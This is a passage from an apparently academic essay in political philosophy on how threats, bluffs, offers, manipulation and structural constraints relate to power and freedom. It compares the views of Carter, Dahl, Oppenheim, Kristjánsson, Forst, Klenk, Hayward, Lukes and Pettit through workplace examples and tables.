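Here p₁ is the probability that someone would prevent the first combination, and so on for all n combinations. The higher the total, the less free B is.

Suppose the bandit stops B on her way to dinner, and consider only three things she might do that evening: keep her money, walk away and have the dinner. These acts can be combined in seven ways, counting each act on its own, and before the bandit appears nobody would prevent any of the seven. He tells her to hand over the money or die, and if she refused, he would kill her with probability 0.9. The table compares this threat with a bluff and with a thief who simply snatches the money.

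| Combination | True threat | Bluff | Snatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the money | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| have dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keep the money and walk away | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| keep the money and have dinner | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| walk away and have dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **expected preclusion** | **2.7** | **0** | **4** |

B can still refuse to give the bandit the money, and she can still walk away and have dinner without it. But she probably can no longer keep the money *and* walk away. The threat therefore prevents a combination of acts, although it doesn't prevent any single act, including the refusal it is meant to deter. Garnett notes that J. P. Day and Kramer use the same argument.

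Snatching the money removes every combination that includes keeping it, while the threat removes only some of them. Carter concludes that violence restricts freedom more than the threat of it does. But the difference can be very small. If the bandit were certain to carry out his threat, B would lose three combinations to him and four to the thief. With ten other acts on the list instead of two, she would lose 1,023 to the bandit and 1,024 to the thief. On a simple count like this, a death threat that is certain to be carried out always leaves just one combination that snatching would remove, which is to keep the money and never do anything else.

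Carter also claims that the more severe the violence A threatens, the more power A wields and the more freedom B loses. This holds for the bandit. If he had threatened to hold B for only an hour, after which she could still have gone to dinner, her expected preclusion would have been 1.8 instead of 2.7. But threats can be terrifying without preventing much. A torturer might threaten an agonising one-second shock that does no injury. Few people would defy him, though almost everything that B could have combined with defiance would still be possible a second later. A count of prevented combinations therefore leaves out most of the power that the threat of pain gives A over B.

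### Threats that nobody has made

The bandit restricts B's freedom only if he would really shoot. Carter calls a threat "true" only if A is both determined and competent to carry it out. If both conditions hold, then if B did x, A would prevent her from doing something else. A's statement is only evidence that this conditional is true.

A can restrict someone's freedom without saying anything. An employer who would dismiss anyone who complained restricts his staff's freedom by the same amount whether he announces this, hints at it or never mentions it. By this reasoning, the woman who deleted her complaint had lost the freedom to both complain and keep her job before she wrote a word, when her employer became firmly disposed to dismiss people for complaining. She would have lost it even if she had never wanted to complain.

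This is a considerable improvement on Dahl's formula, which applies only if A acts. It is also more informative than Oppenheim's condition that A would punish B for complaining, because it measures how much the punishment would take away. An employer who is 20 per cent likely to dismiss her restricts her less than one who is 90 per cent likely to, and one who would only move her to a worse desk restricts her hardly at all.

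A bluff has the opposite combination of effects. A threatens B with a penalty that he never would or could impose, and she believes him and complies. He has exercised power over her, since she would have acted differently if she had known the truth. But the penalty would not have followed if she had refused, so he has prevented nothing, and her overall freedom is unchanged.

A second kind of exception occurs when A threatens to hurt somebody B loves. B may comply at once, even though the penalty would not stop B herself from doing anything.

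Carter treats both exceptions as marginal in politics, where people want many others to comply for a long time. Someone who never carries out a threat cannot sustain that compliance. He argues that legal systems rarely penalize third parties because people react to such penalties too unpredictably and resent them too much, and governments anticipate the resentment.

He is right about bluffing if enough people are threatened, since sooner or later one of them will test the threat. A law that nobody enforced would not deter a whole population for long. But an employer with six frightened staff may bluff successfully for twenty years without being tested. Dictatorships have often threatened third parties, such as the families of dissidents, because some dissidents are willing to suffer themselves. Such threats sometimes work despite the resentment they cause.

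### Dismissal and disgrace

A bandit with a gun would use force to stop B. An employer who dismisses B doesn't physically restrain her, so it is less obvious how the prospect of dismissal restricts what she is free to do.

Carter's answer starts from what money does. Someone who tries to board a plane without a ticket will very probably find that the airline's staff stop her. If she buys a ticket, they let her through. In a society that enforces property rights, money makes other people less likely to prevent one from doing things, so losing money makes them more likely to. For B, the chain runs like this:

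- if she sent the complaint, her employer would dismiss her;
- if he dismissed her, she would be unable to pay for a flight to see her sister;
- if she did not pay, the airline would prevent her from boarding.

None of these events happens, because she never sends the complaint. Carter claims only that all three conditionals are true while she is deciding. He calls the restriction indirect because the people who would finally stop her do not include the person who has power over her.

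Carter argues that B's employer, and not only the airline's staff, would contribute to restricting her freedom, even though the staff act of their own accord and he does not control them. Carter uses Kramer's test of causal contribution, on which something contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. The employer's disposition to dismiss B and the airline's disposition to turn away people without tickets are together sufficient to prevent her from both complaining and flying. If either were absent, she could do both.

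That is a good reply if we want to know what makes B less free, but many people meet its test, including the airline's staff and any other employers who would refuse to hire her. The test alone is therefore not enough to identify who has exercised power over B. For that we need Stoppino's definition, which depends on whose interests her silence serves and whether it comes about through her will. The airline doesn't benefit from her silence.

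Penalties can also consist in disgrace or exclusion. Suppose a religious community would expel B for marrying outside it, and she works for one of its members. Expulsion might lead him to dismiss her, she would then lose income, and other people would keep her out of places she could not pay to enter. Each step makes the outcome less certain. If the probabilities are 0.9 that the community would expel her, 0.5 that her employer would then dismiss her and 0.6 that she would then be unable to pay for some particular thing, the threat precludes that thing with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. The chain can also be short, as in places where publicly labelling a person as belonging to a certain race might be enough for others to attack them.

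A priest who threatens B with eternal damnation has power over her if she obeys. But if nobody in this world would treat her differently for disobeying, the priest has not made her any less free. Carter calls this sanction "purely symbolic" and accepts that it is power without unfreedom, since no human being would carry out the punishment. He thinks such cases are rare because disgrace nearly always removes some of a person's options.

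Shame therefore restricts B's freedom only through what other people would do to her because of it. A woman who would be ashamed to face her mother loses no freedom on this measure if her mother would go on treating her exactly as before. This follows from deciding at the outset that B's desires and fears have no bearing on how free she is, and Carter accepts it.

### Offers, and a threat that adds to freedom

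Threatening the driver with a 10-dollar fine for parking in the space removes a small combination of options, which is to park there and still have the 10 dollars. Offering her 10,000 dollars to leave the space empty adds many combinations, because she can now leave it empty and spend the money on things that people would otherwise have stopped her from having. So a weak threat can make her slightly less free, and an offer that is far more likely to change her behaviour can make her freer. Carter can agree with Steiner that neither the threat nor the offer removes her freedom to park, and still explain why people object to threats and not to offers.

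He holds this view even about unwelcome offers. In the film *Indecent Proposal*, a millionaire offers a married couple an enormous sum if the wife will spend a night with him. By some definitions, the couple does not accept freely, but the offer still gives them options they did not have before.

Counting combinations also helps with the Christmas bonus that an employer withholds from people who complained. On Connolly's definition, an observer had to decide whether the bonus was part of normal pay or a gift. On Carter's measure, the observer only has to estimate what B could have expected, without deciding what she was entitled to. If the employer has paid everyone a bonus for fifteen years, the chance that B could complain and still spend this year's bonus might have been 0.95. His new rule reduces that chance to nearly nothing, so he has restricted her freedom. If he has never paid a bonus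 and invents one for people who don't complain, he hasn't restricted it. But the measure also counts an employer who stops being generous as restricting people's freedom, even if he owed them nothing.

Carrying out a threat can also increase the threatened person's freedom. A gambler who doesn't trust himself might ask a casino to bar him. The manager could then threaten to lift the ban unless the gambler stops criticising him in the local paper. Lifting it would give the gambler an option he would rather not have. Carter thinks that such preferences for fewer options are unusual and limited to particular temptations, or to occasions when people have too little time to choose well. A shopper may reasonably prefer six brands of toothpaste to sixty-six, but hardly anyone wants fewer religions to choose from.

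Because there are so many exceptions, the link between power and lost freedom is an empirical generalisation, not a matter of definition. Carter sees this as an advantage over the republican theory of Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, who define freedom partly as the absence of the kinds of power they want to limit. He argues that if freedom simply means not being subject to such power, then citing the loss of freedom as a reason to limit that power only repeats the definition. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) explains that he had disagreed with the republicans about the meaning of freedom, not about the policies they favour.

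Garnett argues that being unprevented and being uncoerced are different goods, and that people under coercive control are less free even if nobody prevents them from doing anything. A theory of negative freedom should therefore include both. The successful bluff supports him. If B spends years doing what A wants for fear of a penalty that A would never impose, it is odd to tell her that she was as free as anyone the whole time. Carter can correctly say that she acted unfreely and that A had power over her. Whether he also needs to say that she was a less free *person* depends on how broadly one defines "free". That question matters less for a definition of power over others, because both writers can agree that A controlled what she did.

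### The same office under four definitions

Suppose B wants to report her unpaid overtime to the inspectorate, and her employer would prefer that she didn't. In the first case, he tells her he will dismiss her if she reports it, and he means it. In the second, he makes the same threat but would not carry it out. In the third, he would dismiss her but has told nobody. In one version of this case, B guesses what he would do and keeps quiet, and in the other she suspects nothing and sends the report. In the fourth, he offers her 2,000 dollars to drop the matter, money he would not otherwise have paid her, and she accepts.

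The table gives a verdict on whether he has exercised power over her or, for Oppenheim, whether he has power over her. The verdicts for Dahl, Oppenheim and Kristjánsson are inferences from their definitions. Those for Carter follow his own analysis, except the one on an employee who suspects nothing, which is also an inference because he does not discuss that case.

| Case | Dahl | Oppenheim | Carter | Kristjánsson |
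|---|---|---|---|---|
| True threat | Yes: his words make her silence more likely | Yes: he would punish her for reporting | Yes, and she is less free: she cannot report and keep her job | Yes: he puts an obstacle in her way and owes her a reason |
| Bluff | Yes: the effect on her is the same | No: he would not punish her | Yes, but she is no less free: he would prevent nothing | Probably: he is answerable for her fear, if fear is an obstacle |
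| Unannounced punishment, B guesses | No: he has done nothing whose effect the formula could measure | Yes: he would punish her | Yes, and she is less free, exactly as with the true threat | Yes: one can reasonably ask why he has not ruled out dismissal |
| Unannounced punishment, B suspects nothing | No: she behaves as she would have anyway | Yes: he would punish her | No, but she is less free: she cannot report and keep her job | Yes: the obstacle is there whether or not she notices it |
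| Offer | Yes: it makes her silence more likely | No: he neither prevents nor punishes anything | Yes, and she is freer: she has a new option | No: a plain offer adds to her options |

Dahl and Oppenheim disagree in every row but the first. Dahl looks at what B does because of something A has done, while Oppenheim looks at what A would do if B acted. Carter considers the two questions separately, so he can agree with Dahl that the bluffer exercises power and with Oppenheim that the bluffer leaves B free to report. Under Dahl's later, preference-based definition, his "no" would become a "yes" where B guesses correctly.

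Kristjánsson's verdict on the bluff is the least certain. If an obstacle must actually make the consequences of reporting worse for B, a bluff is not an obstacle, and the man who frightened her into silence with a lie has exercised no power over her. That would be odd for a theory about what people must answer for, since he has more to answer for than an employer who honestly tells her the firm's policy. It is better to count her fear as an obstacle.

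The verdicts also matter to an inspector deciding which offices to visit. If he asks staff whether they are afraid to report their employer, he will find only the office with the bluffer, while old letters of dismissal will lead him only to the one where nobody suspects anything.

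## 2007 to 2026: whether manipulation counts as power

The staff of an office might wrongly believe that the deadline for claiming overtime has passed. An inspector who asked whether they were afraid and read every letter of dismissal would not discover this. If their employer told them so, he has kept them from claiming without threatening anyone. Carter compares two rooms to decide whether a false belief of this kind makes people less free.

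Carter compares two rooms. In the first, an example he takes from Kramer, someone has locked B in, and the door will open only if she types a 200-digit code that she does not know. In the second, A has led B to believe that he locked her in, but he did not. B may well spend the afternoon in either room, but Carter holds that she is unfree to leave the first and free to leave the second.

He asks what would happen if B tried her best to leave. In the first room she would almost certainly fail because of what other people had done, since a 200-digit code has 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations. In the second she would turn the handle and walk out. Her false belief explains why she doesn't try, but it would not make her fail if she did.

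How unfree B is in the first room depends on the length of the code and on how soon she wants to leave. Suppose the code had only three digits and each attempt took ten seconds. She could try 360 of the 1,000 possible codes in an hour, so she would have a 36 per cent chance of getting out in that time, and she would be sure to get out within three hours. On Carter's measure, whoever locked her in would have prevented her from leaving within an hour with a probability of 0.64, but would not have prevented her from leaving within three hours.

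### Knowing how and knowing that

B doesn't know how to leave the first room, while in the second she doesn't know that she can leave. Carter thinks only the first kind of ignorance restricts freedom. His political example is a government that bars a 20-year-old woman from studying medicine for the next ten years. From the moment of the ban, she is unfree to perform a certain operation at 30, because she will not know how to do it.

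Carter counts any fact that B needs to succeed as know-how, even if we would describe her as knowing *that* something is the case. For example, a passenger may need to know *that* the train to her town is marked with the name of a city further down the line, and this is part of knowing *how* to get home. The fact that an option exists is different, because B could succeed without knowing it if she happened to try.

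A lie may or may not make a person unfree to do something. Suppose B's employer tells her that the deadline for claims was last month, when it is three weeks away. She is still free to claim, because she would get her money if she sent a claim anyway. Now suppose he gives her an address that the labour inspectorate left years ago. She is unfree to claim until she finds the right address, because a claim sent to the old one would never arrive.

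Carter accepts Stoppino's view that A exercises power over B only if B could have done otherwise. The lie about the address is therefore preclusion, like the mail filter that deletes her messages, while the lie about the deadline is an exercise of power that leaves her freedom intact. On this analysis, neither kind of lie is both an exercise of power and a loss of freedom. A threat can be both because it rules out a combination of acts. The lie about the deadline rules out no combination, since B could still claim, keep her job and do everything else she had planned.

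Carter divides psychological influence in the same way. Advertisements, flags and anthems change what people are inclined to do, but people can still do otherwise, so these are forms of power that don't make anyone unfree. Brainwashing can make some actions impossible by making certain thoughts impossible, so Carter classes it as preclusion. He suspects that Stoppino classed it as power because he saw that it wasn't quite violence and had no category for preclusion. If A gives B a phobia that stops her from boarding planes, A takes an option away, and a therapist who cures the phobia gives it back. Carter thinks that neither has exercised power over her.

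It follows that A can lose his power over B by manipulating her too thoroughly. A cult leader has power over a follower if he talks her into giving him her savings, but not if he conditions her so deeply that she can no longer refuse. Carter also denies that A has power over B when he pushes her out of a room. But B does nothing in that case, whereas the follower goes to the bank, fills in the form and answers the clerk's questions. It is therefore much harder to deny that the leader controls her through her will.

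Brainwashing is also a hard case for Carter's test. If the follower tried to keep her money, she would succeed, just as B would succeed in leaving the unlocked room. To call the follower unfree, Carter must say that she has become unable even to try. But someone completely convinced that a door is locked may also be unable to try to leave, in any ordinary sense of trying. Carter could reply that B can at least test the handle. Most false beliefs can be tested in some such way, but on this reply the difference between a lie and brainwashing is one of degree.

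### False beliefs that restrict choice

Connolly's definition treats the two lies alike because the employer is responsible for both, and the definition covers difficulties in recognising one's interests as well as in pursuing them. The false deadline makes it harder for B to recognise that she would gain by claiming now, and the false address makes it harder for her to pursue the claim. The definition applies whether or not she would have succeeded if she had tried.

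Kristjánsson's view supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Freedom as a moral concept* (1990), the doctoral thesis that preceded *Social Freedom*, he requires that A be responsible for "a real obstacle to choice/action". He adds that internal bars cannot constrain B's freedom if no other agent is responsible for them. A mistaken belief is an internal bar. If B misread the rules and nobody had any reason to correct her, she is not unfree. If her employer lied to her about the rules, he is responsible for her mistake, so that reason for excluding it no longer applies. It is reasonable to infer that his lie constrains her and, since Kristjánsson equates constraining B with exercising power over her, that he has exercised power over her.

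The lock in Carter's second room is imaginary, so one could argue that B faces no "real" obstacle. But Kristjánsson's phrase covers obstacles to choice as well as to action, and B can hardly choose an option she thinks she doesn't have. Kristjánsson also holds that people can be free to do particular things without being autonomous, so the employer doesn't make B unfree just by weakening her independent judgement. The employer's lie has to obstruct a particular choice or action, as the false deadline does.

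These verdicts fit B's grievance better than Carter's do. When she learns the truth, she will complain that her employer deprived her of the chance to claim, and hearing that she had been free to claim all along would be little comfort. Carter answers a similar worry about threats by saying that people who give in to them act unfreely, but that answer is harder to use here. B feared no sanction and had a good alternative, so she acted freely by Oppenheim's definition and also by Olsaretti's, unless what counts is what she believed about her alternatives.

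Philosophers who study free will have looked for the loss elsewhere. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, identify a group of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and moral responsibility. On these views, it matters who put a belief in B's head as well as what she could have done once it was there. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, defends a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy and argues that it is essential to understanding what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination. Carter could accept that social autonomy matters, but he would deny that losing it reduces the number of things B is free to do.

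### Power through reasons

In *Noumenal Power* (2015), the philosopher Rainer Forst argued that power essentially consists in influencing people's reasons. As Gilabert explains this view in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, A has power over B if he can intentionally get her to think or do something she otherwise would not, by affecting what she takes to be reasons for it. The reasons need not be good ones. Gilabert borrows T. M. Scanlon's distinction between operative reasons, which people accept, and normative reasons, which they ought to accept. The false deadline gives B an operative reason not to claim, although she has no normative one.

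For Forst, manipulation is as clear a case of power as a threat or a sound argument, because all three change what B regards as a reason. A must also have intended the effect. The employer who never knew that B had drafted a complaint therefore did not silence her in this sense, although her fear of him gave her a reason to delete it.

Amy Allen objected that this tends towards the cliché that nobody can oppress you without your permission. If power works through reasons B accepts, B may seem partly to blame for accepting them. Gilabert replies that one can study the reasoning of oppressed people without blaming them for it. They often ask themselves whether and when to resist, and he thinks it condescending to write as if they shouldn't. This is a good reply for people who know how power is being used on them, but it helps less with manipulation, since B cannot ask herself whether to resist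 a lie she has not discovered.

Forst, like Stoppino, excludes physical force from power. On his view, a dictator who threatens a dissident exercises power over her, but if he imprisons or kills her, he treats her as a mere object, and his power over her has probably broken down. Gilabert objects that people ordinarily say someone has the power to kill or imprison another, and that a threat to imprison B would not move her unless she thought A had the power to do it. He adds that dictators sometimes buy rifles and build cells to get rid of dissidents, whether or not this frightens anybody else. Gilabert says that if A shoots C and thereby deters B from protesting, A has exercised power over B through her reasons and over C through brute force.

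Gilabert also complains that Forst never explains what would make one definition of power better than another. His own standard is practical, in that people who argue about how to organise society need a definition that doesn't rule out any side's claims in advance but still directs attention to what agents can do. He proposes that A has power over a subject to the extent that A can voluntarily determine whether the subject exists or behaves in a way that brings about some outcome. The subject may be another person, a thing, or A himself, as when someone has the willpower to get up at five.

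On this definition, the false deadline, the false address, the advertisement and the brainwashing are all exercises of power, and so are pushing B out of the room and convincing her to leave. Gilabert also addresses cases with two sufficient causes. For example, when the line manager and the owner each warn B not to complain, neither has any power under Dahl's formula. Gilabert argues that we should ask whether the outcome would have come about in exactly the same way without the manager's warning. It would not, because B's silence could not then have resulted from that warning. The manager therefore counts as exercising power, but this makes the counterfactual very easy to satisfy.

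Gilabert's phrase "to the extent that" distinguishes lying from arguing more than he points out. A dealer who describes cars truthfully can get B to buy a sound car but not a wreck, while a dealer willing to lie may be able to sell her either. The second dealer can determine more of what B does, so he has more power over her, even when both sell her the same car with the same true description.

But B can't tell from a difference in degree whether somebody has manipulated her. An honest expert whom everyone trusts may determine more of what people do than a clumsy liar can. Gilabert sensibly treats the means A uses as a separate question from whether A has power, but this leaves manipulation undefined.

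### Must manipulation be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this definition, A manipulates B when he intentionally and covertly influences her decision by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she decides. The influence is covert if B is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by asking herself what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

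Lying is one way to do this. A man who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely tell her that her mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also work without planting a false belief, by subtly playing on guilt or desire, or by exploiting a common bias, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first figure mentioned. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria probably manipulates its customers if it puts the healthy food at eye level so that they will take it without thinking. A nutrition label does not, because it encourages people to stop and compare. They add that manipulation may be justified if it does enough good.

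Susser and colleagues also write that manipulation directs people towards ends they might wish to avoid, without constraining them. They agree with Carter about B's options, though they see a serious harm to her autonomy. Secrecy matters because someone who knows about an influence can take it into account, as she would anything else relevant to her decision.

Michael Klenk disputes this in *(Online) Manipulation*, using an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty and thinks she should feel guilty. She cancels the trip. Mike doesn't have to hide any of this. In an example of Klenk's own, an expert in targeted advertising starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday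 approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also objects to what follows from requiring manipulation to be hidden. A car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the more expensive model. Under this requirement, the salesman manipulates her only if she fails to notice what he is doing. Klenk thinks that whether she is manipulated should not depend on her alertness or luck. The requirement also suggests that people who fall for such tricks have failed in a duty to notice them, and that a government could abolish manipulation by training customers and leaving salesmen alone.

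This argument is less damaging than the examples. Susser and colleagues say that manipulators succeed only if the target is unaware, but also that *attempted* covertness is central. They can therefore say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. He is to blame for the attempt whether or not she noticed it, and a government can forbid attempts. Klenk considers this weaker version and replies that Susser and colleagues reject it, but he overlooks their claim that attempted covertness is central.

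The weaker version doesn't cover Mike's case. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt have usually tried to hide it and failed. But Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty, so he has no reason to hide anything and might cheerfully admit that he is trying to make her feel that way. If he has manipulated her, then a manipulator need not even intend to hide what he is doing.

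Klenk proposes that A acts manipulatively if he aims to get B to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for it. For example, Mike wants Janice to stay at home and would use guilt whether or not she learned anything about New York from it. Klenk calls this attitude "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*. He had earlier called it "carelessness", but that word made manipulators sound lazy, and many plan with great care.

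One can apply the definition by asking why A chose his method. The designers of a meditation app might send users reminders during the day because reminders keep people using the app. If they would have done so even if the reminders gave nobody any reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. Parents of small children often act manipulatively by this standard, since they care about a child's reasons for going to bed but not about revealing them to the child at bedtime. Klenk accepts this, but he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that parents are often right to use it.

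He also suggests that coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added, but his definition doesn't obviously support that. A bandit with a gun creates a real reason for B to hand over her money and deliberately shows her that reason. If reasons created this way count, coercion is not manipulation, as most people would say.

Klenk points out that he has defined manipulative action but not what it is for B to be manipulated. If Janice had shrugged and caught her flight, Mike would have acted just as manipulatively but would not have exercised power over her. If the guilt trip works, he has exercised power over her in Dahl's sense, whether or not she notices. Klenk also says that manipulated behaviour is less free, but he does not yet defend the claim. Carter could agree only if this means that Janice acted less freely, because she was still free to leave.

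### Measuring what B does not notice

People who have been threatened can usually tell a researcher about it, but Susser and colleagues observe that the targets of hidden influence find out only afterwards, if ever. Dahl's formula doesn't rely on what B reports, but it requires an estimate of what she would have done otherwise, which she may be unable to supply.

Suppose 200 employees all have valid overtime claims. Their employer emails half of them, chosen at random, to say that the deadline has passed. Of the 100 who get the email, 94 make no claim. Of the 100 who don't, 70 make no claim. With w as the email and x as making no claim,

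M = 0.94 − 0.70 = 0.24

If a researcher interviewed the 94, none would report any interference. Some would say it was too late, and others that they had never meant to claim. About 24 of them kept silent because of the email, but neither they nor the researcher could be certain which ones. If the employer had written to all 200, there would be no comparison group, and the researcher would have to find a similar firm and hope that it differed in nothing else, as Crenson had to do with Gary and East Chicago. Experimenters who study persuasion by AI systems face the same difficulty and also use comparison groups.

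M doesn't show that the email was deceptive, since an accurate one might have had the same effect. But an observer can find out whether it was deceptive by reading it and looking up the deadline, without judging what employers owe their staff. An observable-conditions account could therefore add truth and falsehood to its list of facts.

A withheld fact is harder to spot, because there is no email to read. A researcher would have to compare people who weren't told the fact with people who were. The research is easier under Connolly's definition, which requires only that A made it harder for B to recognise her interests. A researcher could ask the staff when they think the deadline is. Wrong answers would show that they had trouble recognising their interests, even if none of them would have claimed had they known the deadline. The researcher would still have to find out who was responsible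 for the mistake.

### A lie, a withheld fact, an emotional appeal and an honest argument

Suppose B is about to claim overtime and her employer wants to stop her. In the first case, he tells her falsely that the deadline has passed. In the second, a new rule entitles part-time staff like her to claim, but he deliberately leaves it out of the notice he has to send them, so she never learns of it and drops the idea. In the third, he reminds her that the firm's founder paid for her mother's funeral and says that a claim would break the old man's heart, which is true. In the fourth, he shows her records proving that the firm paid for those hours in March, and she checks them and agrees. In each case she doesn't claim, though she otherwise would have.

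The table gives verdicts on whether he has exercised power over her. Carter's verdicts follow his own analysis, and the others are inferred from the definitions.

| Case | Dahl | Carter | Connolly | Kristjánsson | Forst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes: it makes her silence more likely | Yes, but she is no less free: a claim would succeed | Yes: it is harder for her to see that she can claim | Yes, if a false belief is an obstacle | Yes: she accepts a false reason |
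| Withheld fact | Yes, compared with staff who got a full notice | Yes, but she is no less free: she lacks only the knowledge that she can claim | Yes: he is responsible for the notice | Yes, if ignorance is an obstacle | Yes: he meant to keep a reason from her |
| Emotional appeal | Yes: it makes her silence more likely | Yes, but she is no less free: it changes only her inclination | Perhaps: it depends on whether he must answer for her guilt | Perhaps: it depends on whether guilt is an obstacle | Yes: her guilt becomes a reason |
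| Honest argument | Yes: it makes her silence more likely | Yes, but she is no less free | No: it helps her recognise her interests | No: it puts nothing in her way | Yes: she accepts a good reason |

Dahl, Carter and Forst find power in every row, and Gilabert would too. Only Connolly and Kristjánsson distinguish the lie from the honest argument, because they ask what the employer is responsible for. Carter's second verdict would change if the missing fact were something B needed to file a claim, such as a reference number, because withholding it would then be preclusion rather than power.

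People disagree about the emotional appeal because what the employer says is true and B may care about it. If she owes the founder some gratitude, the employer has reminded her of something she might want to weigh. But he knows that gratitude for a funeral is a poor reason to give up wages. Connolly could say that the employer is responsible for a feeling that makes it harder for her to pursue her interests. Susser and colleagues would call the appeal manipulation only if he tried to keep her from noticing how it worked. Klenk would call it manipulative as long as he didn't care whether it showed her any real reason to drop the claim. Klenk's verdict seems better, because B could see what the employer was doing and still lose her wages as a result.

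Klenk's definition goes too far when applied to the honest argument. Suppose the employer chose the records because they would persuade B, and would have forged them if the real ones had been against him. He disregarded whether his method revealed B's reasons, so by Klenk's definition he acted manipulatively. Yet he gave her true and relevant evidence, which she checked for herself. His willingness to forge records gives her good reason to check the next ones too, but it doesn't mean he manipulated her with these.

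## 2008 to 2025: power without a culprit or without an act

The employer who lied to B about the deadline was trying to keep her from claiming. People also lose options when nobody intends it. A family may be unable to find an affordable flat because thousands of strangers have moved house, invested their savings and voted without thinking of that family.

Hayward and Lukes argued about a case like this in their 2008 dialogue. Their example was the housing market in older American cities, which favours rich white people. They agreed that a landlord who turns away black tenants has power over them and must answer for it. They disagreed about "white flight", the move of white middle-class families to the suburbs in the twentieth century.

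The families who left wanted low taxes, good public services and a house that would keep its value. Factories left too, and city governments lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed cheap housing. Hardly anyone who moved away intended this, and no single family could have prevented it by staying.

Lukes held that the housing shortage is an effect of structure, not of power, to the extent that it results from many people pursuing their own interests without coordinating, and an effect of power to the extent that identifiable people or organisations could have made a difference by acting otherwise. He called these people and organisations "powerful because responsible", and included officials who could ease the shortage but don't see it as a problem.

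Hayward thought this left out constraints such as local control. American municipalities decide how to use their land and can spend local taxes on their own residents only. A suburb can therefore ban blocks of flats. People who would have to rent then cannot live there, so they cannot vote for an official who would lift the ban, and the official who keeps it is doing what the voters want.

She traced part of the problem to the Federal Housing Administration. Until the early 1960s it insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American homes, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The officials who wrote its rules exercised power on almost any definition. But the rules also gave white owners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods white, and owners who acted on that interest kept producing unequal results after the agency had stopped discriminating.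 By 2008, the people who could be blamed were officials who had long since left and homeowners worried about the value of their houses.

Lukes repeated his view that people are powerless when structures leave them no choice, even if they pass on harm to others. He also worried that powerful people escape criticism by blaming "the system", as some did after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Evans's decision showed that some officials had more choice than they claimed, though sending a rescue team raises fewer constitutional problems than sending combat troops.

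### Responsibility without fault

Hayward saw the opposite danger in speaking of power only where someone is to blame. A defender of the suburbs could say that nobody intended the pattern, so nobody needs to do anything about it. In response, she drew on the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, which people can share without being at fault. Hayward had argued in 2006 that those who helped produce a relation of domination have to try to understand and change it.

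On this view, a couple who moved to a suburb for its schools did nothing wrong and owe nobody an apology. But they do owe something to the families who stayed, such as support for a plan to share school taxes across the county. This political responsibility to help remove an obstacle differs from moral responsibility as Miller understood it, which requires a person to justify the obstacle.

Lukes also accepted that people can be politically responsible for problems they didn't cause, but he had office-holders in mind. A newly elected governor may have had no part in white flight, yet if she can help remedy its effects, he considers her "responsible and thus powerful". As Morriss's objection suggests, this is backwards, since the governor is responsible for the remedy partly because she has the power to provide it.

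Otherwise Lukes's use of the word seems preferable for power over others, because a relation between A and B needs an A. As he says, people can study and fight a constraint without calling it power. Hayward's view that the couple should support tax-sharing doesn't depend on calling the constraint power either. Some of her cases also contain an agent. For example, the suburban residents who vote to ban flats make that decision as a group and could decide differently.

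The title of the dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?*, comes from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who is about to flatten his house. The driver says that he would lose his job if he refused, and that another driver would soon replace him. His orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East. On Lukes's view, the farmer should keep asking who could have decided otherwise, whereas on Hayward's view he may find no such person and still be subject to power.

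### A master who never interferes

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory there is always an A, but A need not do anything. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out the latest version. A interferes with B's choice if he removes an option, replaces it with another (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresents it to her, or credibly threatens to do any of these. A dominates B in that choice if he has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not he ever does.

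The classic example is a slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes. She needs his permission for everything, although he always gives it. Pettit also describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets her say what she wants at election time. Pettit says she then has latitude but not liberty, because what she may say still depends on the employer's will.

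Republicans call such power "arbitrary", by which Pettit means that nothing checks it, not that its holder uses it unreasonably. Whether the employer has it is therefore largely a matter of fact, since an observer could find out whether a tribunal would reinstate the worker and how often workers win. Pettit needs further judgements to say when A dominates a *person* and not just a single choice. He must judge which choices are important enough to count as basic liberties, and whether B can look A in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to him because of his power to interfere.

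A can dominate B without being at fault, as when a master has inherited his slaves and hates slavery. But Pettit does require A to know about his power, since people cannot interfere by means they don't know they have. Suppose a man inherits a firm and has not yet learned that it owns the house B rents. He cannot threaten to evict her to control what she says, so he doesn't dominate her until he finds out. B doesn't need to know about the power. If her landlord knew for years that he could evict her at will, he dominated her all that time, even if she only learns of it later.

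### Possibility and probability

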